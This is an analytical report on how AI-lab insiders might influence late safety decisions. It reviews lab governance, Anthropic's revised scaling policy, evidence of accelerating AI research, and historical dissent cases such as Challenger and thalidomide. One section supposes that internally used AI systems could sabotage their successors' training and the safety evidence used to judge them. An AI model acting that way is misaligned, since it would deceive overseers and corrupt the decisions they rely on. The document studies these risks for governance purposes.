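It is also uncertain how secure the Trust is. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that criticised a "kill switch" through which a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Loops found no such provision in the charter and presumed it is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. After the October filing, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a separate concern in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.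 Employees hold their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. If he is right, employees have some formal authority as a group, though nobody could organise such a vote in the days before a training run.

The Trust can replace directors, who can replace a chief executive, but this takes time, so its influence on a decision due this week depends mostly on whether the chief executive already worries about what the trustees will think.

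### Formal authority at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

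The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require further protections or halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it has formally asked for delays. A few people outside the management therefore have real authority over one of the six decisions, though their power over internal use is less clear.

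In November 2026 OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Someone must approve the model at each step. This is better for safety staff than having to notice a problem and then find someone willing to listen, provided that the reviewers have enough time and can refuse.

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or nonprofit above it. It is part of Google, and the two founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold a majority of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger protections. In the February 2025 version, internal councils, including one devoted to the safety of highly capable AI, review the company's plan for a model that reaches such a level. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal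 use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A concerned insider who serves on one of these councils may have considerable authority, but other insiders have no independent body to appeal to except Alphabet's board.

### How Anthropic changed its rules

Companies write these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

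On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. On 24 February it replaced its existing policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which does not include the earlier general promise to pause.

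Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer stops to build protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its policy therefore separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It also found that lists of required protections drawn up years ahead were too rigid for models whose dangers nobody could describe in detail.

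Anthropic kept some promises to delay, on conditions that depend on its rivals:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
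- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies if several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and one of them is careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic remains free to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases, but it does not promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

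GovAI raised the wider concern that other companies may follow by weakening their own commitments. Anthropic had been the best-known example of a company binding itself in advance, and competitors can now cite its revision when their own staff ask for a firm limit.

The defence has some merit, though. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A promise that a company will abandon under pressure may be worse than an honest plan, because outsiders rely on the promise. The new policy also introduced regular Risk Reports and a path to outside review, and in April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request one.

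The first real test came in November, when Anthropic determined that it had met its current threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to a set of company plans, such as ambitious security research, logging and monitoring of all critical AI development, and further alignment testing. Anthropic would delay only if one of the conditions about competitors held. It had reworded the threshold several times since 2023, so nobody can say exactly what the original policy would have required.

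OpenAI has also changed its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. This change added requirements, but in both cases the company rewrote its rules just as its models approached the situation the rules were meant for.

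When a company replaces a fixed rule with judgement, it matters more who does the judging, which strengthens the case for having careful people inside the company. But the decision to change the rule may matter more than any single decision made under it, and few people take part in that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Someone who stays for years to enforce a limit may find that the company has dropped the limit before a model reaches it.

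### One moment or many small steps

The plan to wait for a late decision assumes that staff will recognise that decision when it comes. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest thing to an official marker of the moment that worries people most, but in 2026 the company itself had trouble saying when it had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Because gains multiply, doubling the pace more than doubles a year's growth. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and two such years in one would multiply it by about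 81.

A company can measure this only by looking back over models it has already built. On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner, who compared the filings, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

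Outsiders with unusual access disagreed about the date too. METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. A person waiting for the decisive meeting could have worked through the summer without knowing whether the company had already crossed the line.

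Some late decisions will still be easy to recognise. Giving a government a copy of the weights and releasing a model with a new dangerous ability are both single events. Companies and lawmakers can also create checkpoints. OpenAI's new reviews do this within the company, and a legal speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes would force somebody to declare that research had reached the limit. Anthropic plans to set out a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Where no such checkpoint exists, the important choice may be one in a series of small extensions to what an AI agent is allowed to do without approval, and the people best placed to object will be the engineers and managers who handle those permissions every day.

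### Why internal use may matter more than release

Most public rules and attention concern release, but a dangerous model can do a great deal of harm before then. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that an AI company's staff rely on heavily. Such systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. This sabotage would also spoil later decisions, because a board discussing the next release would be looking at test results that an earlier model had helped to produce.

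Companies also tend to use weaker protections internally. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they had switched off some safeguards in tests where their models broke into other organisations' systems. Testers often have good reason to work without safeguards, but the least restricted version of a model may then run where the fewest outsiders can see it.

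The formal rules are also less extensive for internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, applies to models in external use, but to internal models only where they might get around human oversight. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Staff may have used the model for weeks by then.

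If much of the danger comes from internal use, the most useful insider may be someone who runs the monitoring or controls access to the model, who may not be senior enough to attend board meetings. Release still matters more for some dangers. A model that helps amateurs make weapons does most of its harm once many people can use it, and its weights are hardest to control once they leave the company.

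### How near these decisions are

Some of these decisions have already begun, and the latest measurements suggest that harder ones are close. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. That rate is roughly tenfold a year, so if the trend held, time horizons would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

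A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so a company might automate most of its programming well before it could do without human researchers.

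Even so, the overall effect on research is already large. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's separate study of Anthropic estimated that progress is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase, with some doubt, to AI's contribution to the work.

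That pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit bottlenecks, or the labs could choose to stop. The extrapolation also rests on evidence from a single company, much of it redacted.

How quickly the decisions follow one another would depend on how much AI progress accelerates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the new evidence as a strong reason to expect fully automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and computing power for experiments has not yet run short, though it could later. If it does, companies may have years to tighten their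 reviews and correct early mistakes. If it doesn't, they could face the choices about internal use, security and a pause all within a few months, and a new employee who needed a year to learn how the company works would miss most of them.

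## How staff without the final say can change a decision

An employee who is in place when a late decision comes still needs a way to affect it. People below the top of an organisation have five main options. They can present evidence, use a formal right to refuse, offer advice or sign a petition, threaten to leave as a group, or take the matter outside the organisation.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first, and the organisation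 loses its best critics.

Evidence, advice and petitions are forms of voice, and a collective threat to leave is voice backed by exit. Staff can also take their concerns outside the company in either case. A formal right to refuse fits the distinction between voice and exit less well, because the person who holds it doesn't need to persuade anyone or threaten to leave.

Hirschman also considered a plan much like waiting for a late decision. He wrote during the Vietnam War, when hardly any senior American official had resigned in public protest. He granted that if a government can do enormous harm, it may help to have some doubters who are pliant enough to still be in office when the crisis comes. But he thought such people tend to stay too long, because the worse the policy becomes, the less able they feel to leave. James Thomson, a former White House official, described how President Johnson's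 administration made its critics harmless. Johnson greeted one adviser who opposed air raids as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When colleagues know in advance what a dissenter will say, they can listen politely and carry on as before.

This section uses a handful of cases because inquiries, historians and journalists have documented them unusually well. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because the record is uneven. Disasters lead to inquiries, and warnings that came true make their authors famous, but few people record objections that quietly worked or turned out to be mistaken.

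### Bringing evidence: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

An insider who brings evidence needs access to the facts, time to collect more, and a listener who can act. Anthropic's safety staff had all three in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025), senior members of the safety team messaged Dario Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release. They worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use it to help create biological weapons.

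The timing was bad for Anthropic because competitors were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Members of the frontier red team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that they shut themselves in a hotel room with outside biosecurity specialists and tested the model while Amodei joined by video. They offered to go without sleep and finish within 72 hours so that the release could stay on schedule. Amodei told them to take longer because they would not do a good job without sleep. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

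The published results show why the staff were unsure. In one trial described in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants averaged 24 per cent with only the internet and 50 per cent with the model as well. Anthropic employees scored 27 and 57 per cent. In both groups, access to the model multiplied scores by about 2.1. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and significantly higher if it multiplied them by 5 or more. No participant wrote a convincing plan without critical errors.

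But on a test of long virology tasks the model scored 69.7 per cent. A score below 50 would have ruled out the higher danger level and a score above 80 would have pointed to it, so the result was inconclusive. Anthropic decided that its existing safeguards were enough for the model, but said there was a "substantial probability" that the next would need stronger ones, and sped up work on them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections. The testing delayed the earlier model's release, but may have had more effect on the release of Claude Opus 4.

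Several things made it easier for the staff to be heard. Anthropic's safety framework already set out what had to happen if a model crossed the threshold, so nobody would have had to decide under pressure how to respond to a bad result. Looking for such results was also the red team's job. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, describes the team's mandate as unique among AI companies and notes that its work also improves Anthropic's reputation for safety. That benefit gives the company a reason to let its staff look for problems.

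Amodei wanted more caution than the staff had proposed. He called even this brief delay "painful", and much of the account comes from him. The episode is good evidence that safety staff can get a few extra days from a sympathetic chief executive. If the tests had gone badly, Amodei would have faced a much harder choice, and nobody knows what he would have done.

### Bringing evidence: the Challenger launch

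On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah learned that the temperature at the space shuttle Challenger's launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets, which had joints sealed with rubber O-rings. The engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared the problem to trying to seal a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

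By the evening they had prepared 14 charts for a teleconference with NASA managers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point the engineers had prevailed.

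Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot that had leaked past the rings on earlier flights. Both men gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend launch. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

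The engineers failed partly because the burden of proof had shifted. Contractors normally had to show NASA that it was safe to fly, but Lund told the Commission that that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger, and had been trying to get better data since October. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could honestly have proved that the joints would fail, because five of them held.

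The warning also never reached the officials responsible for the launch, because Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, decided not to pass it on. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees had he known about it. If he was right, the engineers' evidence was strong enough to persuade someone with formal authority.

People still dispute why the managers reversed the recommendation. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management did so at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan initially chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that actions the Commission had called rule violations followed NASA's rules, and she came to see the disaster as a mistake rather than misconduct (Vaughan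 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, found serious weaknesses in the engineers' presentation. They set a limit of 53 degrees but included data suggesting the rings would hold at 30, and other data showing problems at 75. They had used some of the same charts in earlier presentations that recommended launching. By her account, some engineers favoured the launch, and all but two agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.

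In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly defended the recommendation as technically sound. He explained that the reassuring tests at 30 degrees did not test the seal at all, because they used a solid metal block, which could not flex as a real joint does. He also testified that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching. Much of this is compatible with Vaughan's account, since the engineers could have been right about the danger and still have made a poor case for it in charts they prepared in under an hour.

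Vaughan's research on the years before the launch is even more relevant to someone saving their influence for a late decision. The engineers who objected that night in January 1986 had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings, so they were arguing against their own record. They had not expected damage when they first found it, but they analysed it and judged it acceptable, which set a precedent for accepting a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Safety staff who approve one model after another, each slightly riskier than the last, could also end up arguing against their own record.

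When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. According to Vaughan, people at the other sites had expected Thiokol to stick to its advice, and the top decision-maker at Marshall had been listing whom to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah didn't know this. An objection then might have stopped the launch, but the engineers would have had to contradict their own managers in front of the customer.

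In both cases staff had a serious worry and incomplete evidence. Amodei let his staff take almost a week to find out more. The Thiokol engineers had only a few hours, because they had set the call for 8:15 p.m. to get a decision before the ground crew began fuelling at 12:30 a.m. They also wanted much more than a delay. Their limit of 53 degrees would have applied to every later flight, and Lawrence Mulloy, a Marshall manager, complained that NASA might not be able to launch until April. It is easier for an organisation to allow a few days for a test than to accept a permanent restriction. Concerned insiders may therefore do best to ask for time, if they can use it to learn something.

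### A formal right to refuse

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and Kilminster signed it instead. Mulloy told the Commission that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. Either way, McDonald could not block the launch by withholding his signature. A formal right to refuse works only if nobody else can sign instead.

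Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had a stronger right. The FDA reviewed evidence of a new drug's safety before a company could sell it. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, Kelsey had been there only a month when the William S. Merrell Company's application arrived in September 1960. The company wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, as Kevadon.

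An FDA reviewer had sixty days to respond to an application. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the drug could go to market without further oversight, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The agency had seven full-time and four part-time employees to review all applications. Kelsey asked for advice from Barbara Moulton, a doctor who had resigned from the FDA earlier that year in protest at its closeness to the drug industry. Moulton told her that she could call the application incomplete and ask for more information. Kelsey wrote to Merrell on 10 November, just as her time ran out, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

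Merrell sent more material, and Kelsey kept finding it inadequate. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, pursued her with phone calls, letters and visits, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. At first she believed only that Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe, not necessarily that it was dangerous. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which were eventually found to have affected thousands of babies. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* records that Kelsey had refused to approve the application and that Merrell never brought the drug to market in the United States.

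Kelsey's evidence was no more conclusive than Boisjoly's. Thiokol's managers called the data inconclusive and recommended launch. Kelsey also found the data inconclusive, but she could hold the drug back because the burden of proof was on Merrell. Her refusal gave other researchers time to discover the danger in countries where people were already taking the drug. The option value of waiting depended on this new evidence arriving during the delay. A lab that holds back a model needs a similar source of evidence, such as better tests or incidents elsewhere, or it will face the same choice later with no more knowledge.

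Kelsey was new to the job, but this did little to hinder her because she had formal authority and so didn't need Merrell's trust. She also had relevant expertise, with a doctorate in pharmacology and a medical degree. Her earlier research on malaria drugs had taught her that a mother and her unborn child can react differently to the same drug. She had also reviewed papers for the American Medical Association, so she recognised the names of doctors who kept appearing on weak studies.

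Warsh (2018), following the historian Daniel Carpenter, stresses that Kelsey belonged to a team of chemists and pharmacologists who applied new professional standards, which the story of a lone heroine tends to miss. The rule gave reviewers the power to stop thalidomide, but it took a reviewer with high standards to use it. Other FDA reviewers had the same power and often approved applications despite badly run tests.

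Two differences limit what a lab employee can learn from this case. Kelsey worked for the government, so Merrell could not fire her or change her job. The nearest equivalents inside a lab, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or a member of one of Google DeepMind's review councils, depend on the company for pay and position, and the company can change the rule that gives them power.

Her authority also covered only the sale of the drug. *Frances Oldham Kelsey Dies* (2015) reports that Merrell, expecting quick approval, had already begun sending thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors. The government later estimated that more than 2.5 million tablets went to about 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. A reviewer at an AI lab who can block a model's release but not its internal use would leave a similar gap.

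The near miss helped a pending bill pass in 1962. Among other changes, the new law required the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because a reviewer had missed the deadline to object.

### Advice and petitions

An adviser needs access to the people who decide. Petitioners who lack it hope to make up for that with many signatures or with eminent ones. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tried both approaches in 1945.

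In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up the scientific panel that assisted it. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Ten days later a group of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, under the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report that opposed a surprise attack. They argued that such an attack would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck carried the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Compton left it for him with a covering note, in which he pointed out that the scientists had not considered the lives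 an early end to the war might save.

On 16 June the scientific panel reported that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Its members added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The scientists with the most access therefore supported the decision that their colleagues in Chicago were trying to prevent.

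Oppenheimer and the others may have weighed the arguments and honestly disagreed with Franck, since a demonstration could have failed and the war was killing people every day. Officials may also have chosen advisers who shared their outlook, or working closely with those officials may have changed how the advisers thought. We can't tell from the record how much each of these mattered. But gaining access may favor people who already agree with the leadership, or lead others to agree, which is a risk for anyone who hopes to gain access first and use it for caution later.

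Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, carried 70 signatures, all from Chicago. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August, while Truman was abroad. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

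By 1945 Groves deeply distrusted Szilard, even though Szilard looks almost like an ideal early arrival. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939. His petition also represented only part of the laboratory. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender.

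A lab employee today could deliver a message much more easily than Szilard could. Amodei's staff reached him directly, whereas Szilard had to rely on a general who disagreed with him. But the recipient may still disagree, and Truman might well have read the petition and gone ahead. The scientists had more success after the war, when they campaigned in public and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. That took about a year and concerned a law rather than an imminent attack.

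### The collective threat to leave

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a threat to leave can be. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories, soon more than 700 of about 770 employees, included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday the company had announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

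Only OpenAI's board had the formal authority to choose the chief executive. The staff won because the company was worth very little without them and they could credibly threaten to leave all at once. Many of them were newcomers, since the company had roughly doubled in size that year. They also had a financial reason for their demand, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion.

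The staff wanted their chief executive, Altman, back and were not acting for the sake of caution. They forced out a board whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. But the dispute was not simply one of safety against speed. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events, found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

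A concerned insider would find it difficult to repeat this. Colleagues who threatened to leave to stop a profitable release would be acting against their financial interest as shareholders, and there may be no rival offering to hire the whole staff to work more slowly. If only the most worried employees are willing to leave, the company may be glad to see them go. It then loses the people who would have objected next time, as Hirschman's account of exit predicts.

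The threat to quit will probably also weaken as AI improves. In 2023 OpenAI could not have trained its next model without its researchers. A company whose AI systems do most of the research could lose far more people and still continue its work, and decisions made just before transformative AI are likely to come at about that time. A few specialists might keep their bargaining power for longer if the company needs them to check the AI's work and knows it.

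Staff have pushed for restraint in large numbers at least once, at Google in 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Within two months of the letter, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles ruling out building AI for weapons. The staff had a real effect, though the contract was a tiny part of Google's business. That effect lasted only while the company thought it worth preserving, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons.

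People outside the company can use a small version of the same threat. A candidate with a job offer can ask for a change in safety policy before accepting, or decline and say why. Labs compete hard for a limited number of researchers, so recruiters have a reason to pass the message on. One refusal will rarely change much, but the candidate doesn't have to wait years to make it.

### Going outside

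Staff who have failed to persuade their managers can turn to the press, a regulator or the public. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was no longer seriously trying to build a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and his departure had no visible effect on the project.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox reported on the practice in May, and within days the publicity led OpenAI to end it and release most former staff from their agreements. Publicity was unusually likely to work in this case because the terms were embarrassing, few people would defend them, and dropping them did not slow the company's research.

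In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
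- promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed

The letter's central argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal conduct. An employee who warned the public that a lawful training run was dangerous might have had no protection.

California closed part of this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports.

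The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices something alarming may have to rely on older laws about illegal conduct. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't protect reports to a journalist. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

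Speed is the greater problem for late decisions. The law can protect an employee from dismissal, but it does not give the attorney general a quick way to stop a training run that starts tomorrow. An official who receives a technical warning must first understand it, probably with help from experts who have never seen the model. Reporting outside the company is better suited to changing the rules before the next decision or investigating a past one. For example, the Online Ethics Center records that McDonald told the Presidential Commission about the teleconference held before the Challenger launch. It was too late to save the crew, but without him the investigators might have taken much longer to find out that anyone had objected.

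Going outside the company also makes other channels harder to use. Colleagues may stop sharing information with someone who has spoken to the press, and leaders may see all safety staff as a source of trouble. The most trusted insiders therefore have the strongest reason to keep quiet in public. An open letter with many signatures spreads the risk, and more than 1,200 lab employees signed one in July 2026.

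### Authority, access, tenure and numbers

| Case | Right to block | Access to those deciding | Time in the job | People objecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | None, though the safety framework set limits | Direct | Senior staff | A small team | Release slightly late |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's managers held it, not the engineers | Middle managers only | Years | Two to the end | Launch went ahead |
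| Thalidomide, 1960–61 | Yes | Kelsey was the one deciding | One month when the application arrived | One reviewer, with a team behind her | Merrell never brought the drug to market in the US |
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | None | Blocked or delayed | Years | 7, then 70 | US used the bomb |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | None | Direct | Mixed, with many newcomers | Over 700 of about 770 | Board gave way |
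| "Right to Warn", 2024 | None | Through the public | Mixed | 13 | State law a year later, with many other causes |

Formal authority made the clearest difference. Kelsey could stop a powerful company within a few months of starting work, while scientists who had been on the Manhattan Project from the start could not get a petition to the president. The Thiokol engineers had to rely on their managers' authority, which was much less useful because the managers could reverse the recommendation in half an hour.

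Access to a decision-maker was useful mainly when that person was willing to listen. Amodei was willing, and a short delay followed. Oppenheimer's panel had better access than any other scientists in 1945 and used it to support the bombing. The engineers at Thiokol might have gained a great deal from one conversation with the launch director.

Length of service mattered least, which counts against the advice to join early and wait. Kelsey and many of the OpenAI signatories were new. The engineers with years of experience had also spent those years approving flights. But senior staff alerted Amodei, and at most companies people need time to become senior. Tenure may therefore help by leading to a position with access or authority. If so, someone hired directly into such a position could skip most of the wait.

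Staff changed decisions by acting together in large numbers when the organisation could not function without them. The 700 OpenAI employees could have left the company with almost no staff by resigning. Seventy scientists had little power over the use of a bomb they had already helped to build. Safety staff are a small part of any lab, so they would need many colleagues from other teams to join them, and this support may be hardest to get just when a valuable model is ready.

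The default when evidence is inconclusive mattered as much as any of these factors. It favoured caution in Kelsey's case once she had answered in time, but it favoured launching on the night before the Challenger disaster, although NASA's usual practice was the reverse. An insider can help set the default in advance, in an ordinary month, by writing into a safety framework that an unclear test result means a delay. Someone also has to defend it under pressure, which requires people who will notice, even late in the evening with a customer on the line, that the question has changed from whether it is safe to go ahead to whether anyone can prove that it isn't.

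## Whether people hired early still hold trust and authority

For early hires to influence a decision years later as intended, they must still work at the lab, in a job close to the decision, and the people deciding must still listen to them. The hires must also still want what they wanted when they joined. The leading labs have grown and reorganised so fast since 2022 that there is already some evidence about how often all these conditions hold.

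### People who stayed and rose

Some people who joined early have risen to senior safety roles. Johannes Heidecke came to OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. By 2024 he was head of safety systems, and his work included the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. When their colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September 2026, both stayed and publicly backed some of what he had said. Fortune reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. A junior employee might not have felt safe writing that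 about the company.

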